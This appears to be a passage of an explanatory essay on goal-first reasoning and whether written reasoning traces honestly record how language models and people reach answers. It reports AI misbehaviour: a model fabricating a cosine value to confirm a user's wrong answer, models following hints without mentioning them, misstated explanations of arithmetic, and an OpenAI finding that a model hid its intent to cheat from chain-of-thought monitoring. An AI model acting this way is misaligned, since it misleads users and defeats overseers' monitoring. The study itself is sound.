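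Cox and colleagues argue that committing to an answer early can even be useful. If a model is confident and correct, working everything out again wastes computation. If it makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, it may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake to a wrong one. The reasoning would look bad to a reader because the correct answer wouldn't follow from the steps.

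The early answers could also be changed. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with similar versions that implied the opposite answer, the models changed their answers in 52 to 78 percent of the anachronism questions. All of those answers had been correct, and the models dropped them because of bad reasoning, so a model that changes its answer easily isn't necessarily responding to evidence.

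An early answer does no harm if something independent then checks it. Lean checks a proof the same way whether the prover guessed the key lemma in advance or found it at the end. The harm comes when the reader treats the reasoning itself as that check. The user who got 4 wanted to be sure, but the model's reply repeated their own number and presented it as confirmation, which gave them no new evidence.

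Where an answer came from therefore matters more than when the model settled on it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint favouring one option. Models often switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes trained on the models' activations could predict this behaviour before the model had written any reasoning, even in cases that were hard to spot from the text. Such a prediction is a better warning sign than an early answer alone, which could just mean that the question was easy.

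#### Walking to the car wash

A model can also commit to a wrong answer without being given a hint. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, and Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, later reproduced the error with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B.

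In 210 attempts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. It made no clear recommendation in the other six. Jo tried five versions of the instructions, with and without extended reasoning, and the model recommended walking in at least 85 percent of sampled attempts in each case. Telling it that the car was parked in the driveway didn't fix the problem. Nine of the ten correct answers came with extended reasoning, so thinking for longer may have helped slightly. In an earlier run, a length limit cut off 31 attempts before they reached an answer, which made the benefit look much larger.

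In one attempt, the model compared speed, weather and effort. It briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, but never worked out where the car was. Its points would be reasonable if only the person had to get there. Goal regression would have caught the mistake, because the car must be at the car wash to be washed, and walking leaves it in the driveway. The model went wrong by replacing the goal with an easier question about short trips, not by starting from the goal.

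Jo also looked for the answer in the activations, using another language model trained to answer questions about them. Just before Qwen3-8B made its recommendation, the second model gave "walk" as the answer in 15 of 22 attempts, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also gave "walk" in five of the six attempts that ended in "drive", which suggests that a model can favour one answer and then give another.

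Jo calls this evidence preliminary. The reader was very sensitive to how Jo worded the question. Even with activations from text that included the recommendation, it identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 attempts when asked an open question, compared with 11 when asked to choose between walking and driving. Unrelated text is also a weak comparison, since any question about a trip of 100 metres may suggest walking. A better comparison would be a version of the question in which walking is right, such as going to the car wash to ask about prices.

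#### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on gpt-oss-20b, which its developer trained to reason before answering. Early activations predicted the model's answers less well on every task except anachronisms, and steering barely changed the answers. The researchers suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought, but Jo's results show that extended reasoning doesn't guarantee this. Both experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026, so neither is a good guide to how often the strongest current models settle on an answer early.

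### Honest errors

A wrong step may also be an honest error. A student who squares both sides of √(x + 3) = x − 3 and reports 1 as a solution isn't trying to reach 1. The forward check will catch this mistake, just as it catches the gap in the cosine reply, but it won't show whether the writer believed the step or made it up to fit the answer.

Changing the target answer often shows whether steps were made up to fit it. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will write 54 whatever total you suggest. It is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to believe a step, but we can check whether it writes the same step when nobody suggests an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the cosine as −0.8939 without a hint and as 0.8 when the user suggested the answer was 4. These are single replies, and a model can answer differently each time. The stronger evidence is that when Lindsey and colleagues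 changed the hint, the model's reasoning consistently changed to match.

If a report contains several errors, their direction is also informative. If each error is independent and equally likely to move the result towards or away from the wanted answer, the chance that ten errors all move it towards that answer is one in 1,024.

Even then, the writer may have believed every step. Similarly, an accountant who rechecks the figures whenever the profit looks disappointing, and stops as soon as it looks right, will correct the errors that lower the profit and miss many of those that raise it. The remaining errors are honest mistakes, but the total still depends on what the accountant hoped to find. Checking welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones would prevent this.

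Researchers can sometimes detect ordinary errors inside a model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that attribution graphs for correct and incorrect arithmetic steps differ measurably. In one case, a model was about to make an error involving subtraction, and strengthening a feature for multiplication just beforehand led it to the correct step. This method may be less useful for detecting motivated reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided 4 by 5 correctly when it produced its false cosine, so a detector trained on arithmetic errors might not flag that calculation.

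## Recording goal-first reasoning honestly

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false cosine was misleading partly because it appeared in what looked like the record of a calculation. Someone who writes out the steps to a conclusion may be claiming that the conclusion follows from them. They may also be claiming that they reached it by those steps, or telling the reader where the target came from.

A record can give a correct result but misstate or leave out how it was reached. The table of eight pourings shows how to get six quarts, but Polya never claimed to have found the moves in that order. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, but wrongly told a user that it had done so by carrying the 1. The surveyor's arithmetic is also right, but the surveyor's report leaves out that the target came from the buyer and seller.

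A proof is usually meant to show only that the conclusion follows. Suppose a student has to show that 5x stays within any chosen distance ε of 10, as long as x is close enough to 2. The usual proof begins "Let δ = ε/5" and then shows that if x is within δ of 2, then 5x is within 5δ = ε of 10. The writer found ε/5 by working backward. The distance from 5x to 10 is always five times the distance from x to 2, so keeping x within ε/5 of 2 is enough. Readers who know the convention won't take "Let δ = ε/5" as a report of the writer's first thought.

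### Should the writer show the search?

Descartes thought the ancient geometers had hidden their searches on purpose. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in the 1620s, he accused Pappus and Diophantus of concealing their method because it would have looked too easy. In his 1641 replies to objections to the *Meditations*, he wrote more mildly that the ancients valued analysis so highly that they kept it to themselves. He added a better reason to show the search, which is that a synthesis can force a reader to agree but doesn't satisfy someone who wants to learn, because it doesn't show how anyone discovered the result.

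The accusation is hard to reconcile with Pappus's description of analysis, which he wrote for students of geometry. Descartes also left things out himself, and he ended his *Geometry* of 1637 by hoping that readers would thank him for leaving them the pleasure of discovering what he had omitted.

Polya's complaint was more practical. He thought an intelligent reader wants to see both that each step is correct and what it is for. In a 1949 article, "With, or Without, Motivation?", he gave a proof that introduces a strange sequence of numbers without explanation, then went through it again to show how someone could come up with that sequence.

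A writer can give the motivation Polya wanted by explaining what a step is for, without claiming anything about how they found it. For example, "We want 5 times the distance to be less than ε" explains the choice of ε/5 even if the writer copied the proof from a textbook.

Writers have good reasons to leave out the rest of the search. Goedel-Architect often disproves its own lemmas, and someone who only wants to check a finished proof doesn't need to see the disproved ones. A visible search can also confuse readers about which way the steps run, as in the student proofs that start from the goal and end at 1 = 1. For most proofs, the forward argument with a sentence or two of motivation is enough.

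The biologist Peter Medawar made a stronger complaint about experimental science in his 1963 talk "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?" He argued that the usual order of introduction, methods, results and discussion misrepresents how scientists think, though he wasn't accusing them of making up results. The order suggests that they collect observations without expecting anything and only then interpret them. In his view, a hypothesis comes first and determines which observations are worth making, so he proposed putting the discussion at the beginning.

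The strength of experimental evidence can depend on whether the hypothesis came before the data, while a proof is equally good whichever idea came first. Fixed headings are still defensible, since they make papers easier to use and scientists arguably know this convention as well as mathematicians know theirs.

### When readers rely on the order

Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated hypotheses, all of them false, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test comes out positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the paper presents the one positive result as the hypothesis the researcher set out to test, readers will think the result had only a 5 percent chance of being a fluke. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Many researchers now guard against it by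 registering a dated hypothesis before they collect data.

Laboratory notebooks serve a similar purpose. Scientists date the pages and cross out mistakes with a single line, so the original entry stays legible. Until March 2013, US patent law generally favoured the first person to invent something over the first to file, so a dated page could help decide who owned a patent. A tidy summary written a year later would have been much weaker evidence, even if it was all true.

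People who monitor language models also rely on the history of the reasoning, because they read a model's chain of thought to learn why it is doing something and what it might do next. They can't learn either from an argument the model made up afterwards, even if the argument is valid.

#### What developers ask of their models' reasoning

Developers often train models by rewarding only the result. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes how ServiceNow trained a 15-billion-parameter model. The model earned a reward in mathematics if its final answer was correct, and in programming if its code passed a set of tests. It lost some of the reward if its output came close to a limit of 16,000 tokens. The reward did not depend on whether the chain of thought described how the model had reached its answer.

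In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for an accurate history of the model's reasoning as well as a valid argument. The constitution allows the reasoning before an answer to be exploratory, but says that it should be continuous with the answer and reflect the true reasoning behind the model's behaviour.

Training a model to record its reasoning honestly is difficult, because a developer can reward only what a trace looks like. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

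### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN, the backward-chaining medical program, could give an accurate history of its reasoning because it worked with explicit rules and kept a record of its goals. A doctor could type WHY to find out the reason for a question, and MYCIN displayed its current goal and the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the goal that this one served, and so on up to the original goal. HOW worked in the other direction, listing the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion.

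The gardener's program described earlier could do the same. At the question of whether the roots smell bad, WHY would show the rule that bad-smelling roots are rotting and the current goal, which is to find out whether these roots are rotting. A second WHY would show the rule about overwatering. Once the program has inferred that the plant had too much water, HOW would list the overwatering rule and the two facts that met its conditions.

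The feature grew out of a simpler command called RULE. Randall Davis changed it to WHY and added a history tree, which let the doctor follow the whole chain of goals. The explanations described the program's own reasoning, not a doctor's. Scott, Clancey and colleagues note in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a program giving medical advice doesn't have to imitate the way people think. They expected experts and other users to accept such a program more readily if it could explain what it did.

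MYCIN's explanations covered only what its programmers had written as rules. They initially wrote the part that chose a treatment as ordinary code, so MYCIN couldn't produce explanations for its drug choices as it did for its diagnoses.

#### Clancey's criticism

William Clancey, who had worked on the explanations, tried to use them to teach medical students and found they helped surprisingly little. In his 1983 paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argued that much of the knowledge behind the rules was missing from the program.

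One rule in MYCIN advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason knows when to break the rule, such as when a child has a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat.

Another rule, about a possible cause of meningitis, first checked that the patient was at least 17 and then whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age condition was there mainly to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. WHY presented both conditions the same way, so a student could easily have thought that age was part of the medical evidence. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) discuss a rule that left out a different kind of reason, drug synergism, in which two drugs together have a greater effect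 than the sum of their separate effects. They wanted a program to adjust its explanations to how much the user already knew.

Clancey therefore wanted programs to also represent explicitly how the subject is organised, how to choose what to pursue next, and what supports each rule. This would have given the user better reasons, but he later became more cautious about what such reasons can prove. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in the 1970s he and his colleagues saw the explanation of a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. He came to regard the explanation as a design rationale written after the fact, which doesn't prove the rule correct but helps people understand later why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it.

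MYCIN could reliably report which rules it had used but couldn't justify them. Language models can write a plausible justification for nearly any step, but the reader can't tell from the text whether that justification played any part in producing the answer.

### What appears in models' traces

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted how often language models wrote goal-first reasoning while playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. They classed statements such as "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." as backward chaining. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for this in the traces, along with three other behaviours: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, and setting subgoals.

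Gandhi and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward. By the end, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent. Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often from the start. To test whether this explained the difference, they first trained the models on example solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some sets of examples contained all four behaviours and others only one or two.

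With examples of the right behaviours, Llama improved until it matched Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30 to 35 percent, so the content of the written reasoning mattered, not just its length.

When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. Backward chaining persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking, so the training doesn't suppress goal-first writing in general. Perhaps the other strategies replaced it in the first case because trying combinations of only a few numbers and checking them is often quick enough.

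These counts also cover only what the models wrote. Early in its training, Qwen wrote comments like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, still rejecting wrong results but no longer commenting on them. A model could also stop writing out its backward chaining but still do it, and counting phrases can't show whether that happened.

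Pardinas and colleagues found a small change in the other direction. They had GPT-5.4 divide their model's solutions to competition problems into steps and label each one. After reinforcement learning, backward chaining rose from a share that rounded to zero to 1.0 percent of steps, and checking rose from 5.3 to 8.1 percent. Each step could have only one label, so a step that set a requirement and then did a longer calculation might not have counted as backward chaining. Pardinas and colleagues seem right to draw no separate conclusion from such a small share.

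#### People and models on the same problems

People don't often reason backward aloud either. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud with 450 traces from 15 models, all on the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 scored each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. Longer traces contain more of everything, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length:

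| Element and outcome | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining, all traces | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Backward chaining, correct answers | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Backward chaining, incorrect answers | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Forward chaining, all traces | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Forward chaining, correct answers | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Forward chaining, incorrect answers | 0.78 | 1.25 |

These are average scores, so 0.35 doesn't mean that 35 percent of people worked backward. People and models both showed much more forward than backward chaining. Models scored higher on both, but people had a slightly higher ratio of backward to forward chaining, at 0.32 compared with 0.27.

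The comparison probably understates what people did, because someone thinking aloud tends not to mention well-practised steps. It also doesn't show that working backward leads to correct answers, because correct traces scored higher on most of the 28 elements, including forward chaining.

Someone reading a model's trace to find mistakes gets much less warning than someone listening to a person reason. People's reasoning scored 1.81 for logical coherence when their answer was correct and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models, the scores were 1.94 and 1.76. People who are going wrong often contradict themselves or admit to being lost, but a model's trace usually stays coherent.

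#### Links in the text and links in the computation

A trace can also mislead readers about which steps depend on which. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the links between steps in model traces and labeled them with relations such as inference, checking and contradiction. Human annotators of 31 traces agreed closely on both the kinds of step and the links. Automatic annotation then extended the method to 1,260 traces from five models.

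Lee and colleagues also compared these links with measurements of how much each step causally influenced later ones, and the two didn't match. Vague labels are unlikely to be the main reason, since the annotators agreed about what the text said. Readers can agree that step 12 follows from step 9 in the text even if the model's computation of step 12 depended mostly on something else.

They also found that models built for long reasoning don't use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. The models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and the final answer about six times. A mistake that the model noticed and corrected is therefore not a good reason to reject the answer. But a reader has to work out which steps the answer still depends on, and a good record would show this directly.

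### A way to write it down

A record of goal-first reasoning can prevent most of these misunderstandings if the writer does five things:

1. State the target and where it came from.
2. Write "would suffice" for conditions that would produce the target, and keep "follows" for what the known facts establish.
3. Show where the search reached known facts, or state that it didn't.
4. Go through the steps forward and check each one without assuming the target.
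5. Report what failed, if it affects how far the reader should trust the result.

How a reader should treat a target depends on its source. A puzzle's target can be arbitrary, and the solver only has to reach it. When the target is a customer's guess about a fact, it may be wrong, so it should be recorded as something to test.

The wording in the second item matters because a condition that would suffice may turn out to be false or impossible to meet. Writers often introduce such a condition with "so we need", which can make it sound like the only way to reach the goal. Polya's solver didn't need one quart in the small pail, since the sixteen-move solution works without it.

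How many failed attempts to report depends on what the reader is relying on. A mathematician can leave out every false lemma, because the finished proof doesn't depend on how many there were. A researcher who tested 20 hypotheses has to report all 20. A surveyor valuing a property should say how many nearby sales there were and how they chose the three in the report.

#### Making 32

Gandhi and colleagues give a Countdown puzzle in which the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. Suppose the rules require the player to use every number exactly once. A record could look like this:

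| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 32, set by the puzzle |
| Would suffice | Make 8 from 25, 30 and 3, because 8 × 4 = 32 |
| Would suffice | Make 5 from 25 and 30, because 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Known facts reached | 30 − 25 = 5 |
| Forward check | 30 − 25 = 5, then 5 + 3 = 8, then 8 × 4 = 32, using each number once |
| Failed attempt | 30 + 2 = 32, but 25, 3 and 4 can't make 2 |

The forward check is a complete solution, so a reader in a hurry can skip everything else. The rows above it show why anyone would start by subtracting 25 from 30. They also show which numbers are still available. Once the solver has decided to multiply by 4, that 4 can't be used to make 8, just as the traveller couldn't spend the same money again after buying the ticket.

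The rule about using every number belongs in the record too. Without it, 25 + 3 + 4 would be a simpler answer.

The last row is true, since the closest that 25, 3 and 4 can get to 2 is 25 ÷ 12, or about 2.08. But it belongs in the record only if the solver tried it. Inventing a failed attempt to make the search look more thorough would be as dishonest as leaving out an awkward one. The row is optional in this puzzle because the forward check doesn't depend on it.

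#### Rewriting the cosine answer

The same procedure would have changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply to the user who had worked out floor(5 × cos(23423)) and got 4:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 4, the user's own answer, which they want checked |
| Would suffice | A cosine of at least 0.8 and less than 1 |
| Known facts reached | None that settle it. Every cosine is between −1 and 1, but the model hasn't calculated this one |
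| Forward check | Impossible without the cosine |
| Result | The model can't confirm the answer |

The user doesn't need to see a table. The model could have written, "Your answer is right if the cosine of 23423 is at least 0.8 and less than 1. I haven't calculated it, so I can't confirm your answer. You can check with a calculator set to radians."

This reply is less satisfying than the original because it lacks the confirmation the user hoped for, but it shows them exactly what to look up.

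If the model has a calculator, it can find the cosine and work forward to the correct answer, 3. It then uses the user's answer, 4, only at the end, when it reports that the two answers differ.

### What the wording can't show

A writer can follow all five steps and still unintentionally give a false account of how they reached a result, as the 36 + 59 example shows. Lindsey and colleagues first asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. Their attribution graph for that answer showed two paths. One made a rough estimate, treating the problem as 36 plus something near 60 and reaching a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, using features that work like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The only number that fits both results is 95.

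The only step that the model's explanation shares with this is adding 6 and 9. If the researchers had asked for a goal-first record, the model could have described the school method in that style, and the record would have been just as wrong about how it got the answer.

People also misreport their reasons, even when they are being sincere. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position.

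Goal-first wording is also easy to add afterwards. In *Anchors Enhance Controllability and Reasoning of Diffusion Language Models*, Qu, Huang and Zanette (2026) built a training set by having Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite finished answers to mathematics problems. Each new version had to state the final goal and the quantities needed for it before any calculation, with phrases like "To find X, we need Y" or "Working backwards from the goal", and couldn't use "First", "Then" or "Finally". Claude had to keep the final answer the same and add no information.

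The rewritten solutions read like records of a backward search, but they began as ordinary answers. This isn't dishonest, since Qu and colleagues wanted to control a model's style, and they describe how they did it. But a model trained on such examples can learn to write in goal-first order whether or not it works out the answer that way.

They also tested how well a model could adopt the style. They took a key sentence, which they called an anchor, from each rewritten answer. They used these anchors to train a small model to write one for a new problem, then placed the new anchor in the output of a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank sequence and fills in the words over many rounds, not necessarily from left to right.

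A solution counted as goal-first if it contained a suitable phrase and another language model judged that the reasoning started from the goal. The second test was meant to catch solutions that used the phrases without the structure. Qu and colleagues then took the geometric mean of the share of solutions that passed and the share of correct answers. On school mathematics problems, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.01 without anchors and 71.08 with them. It answered about 66 percent of the problems correctly without anchors, so the lower score means that fewer than 1 percent of its solutions were goal-first. The higher score means that at least half were, even if it answered every problem correctly. Inserting one sentence, averaging about 28 tokens, changed how most of the solution read.

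Diffusion models also don't have to produce text in the order it is read. They can generate the anchor sentence in the middle of the solution before any of the words on either side, and someone who reads the finished text can't tell that this sentence came first.

Showing how a model found an answer therefore requires evidence other than the answer's style. MYCIN's history tree was reliable because it recorded the goals the program was using as it ran. Yang and colleagues' small network writes its backward path first and then reads the answer from it, so the answer depends on that path. For large language models, researchers can change the suggested target, edit the written steps, or intervene on the activations, and see whether the answer changes. Each of these tests requires access to the model, so someone with only the finished text can't run them.

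That reader can still check whether the conclusion follows. In the Countdown puzzle, 30 − 25 + 3 equals 8 however the solution is written, and a machine-checked proof is valid even if its author made up the story of how they found it.
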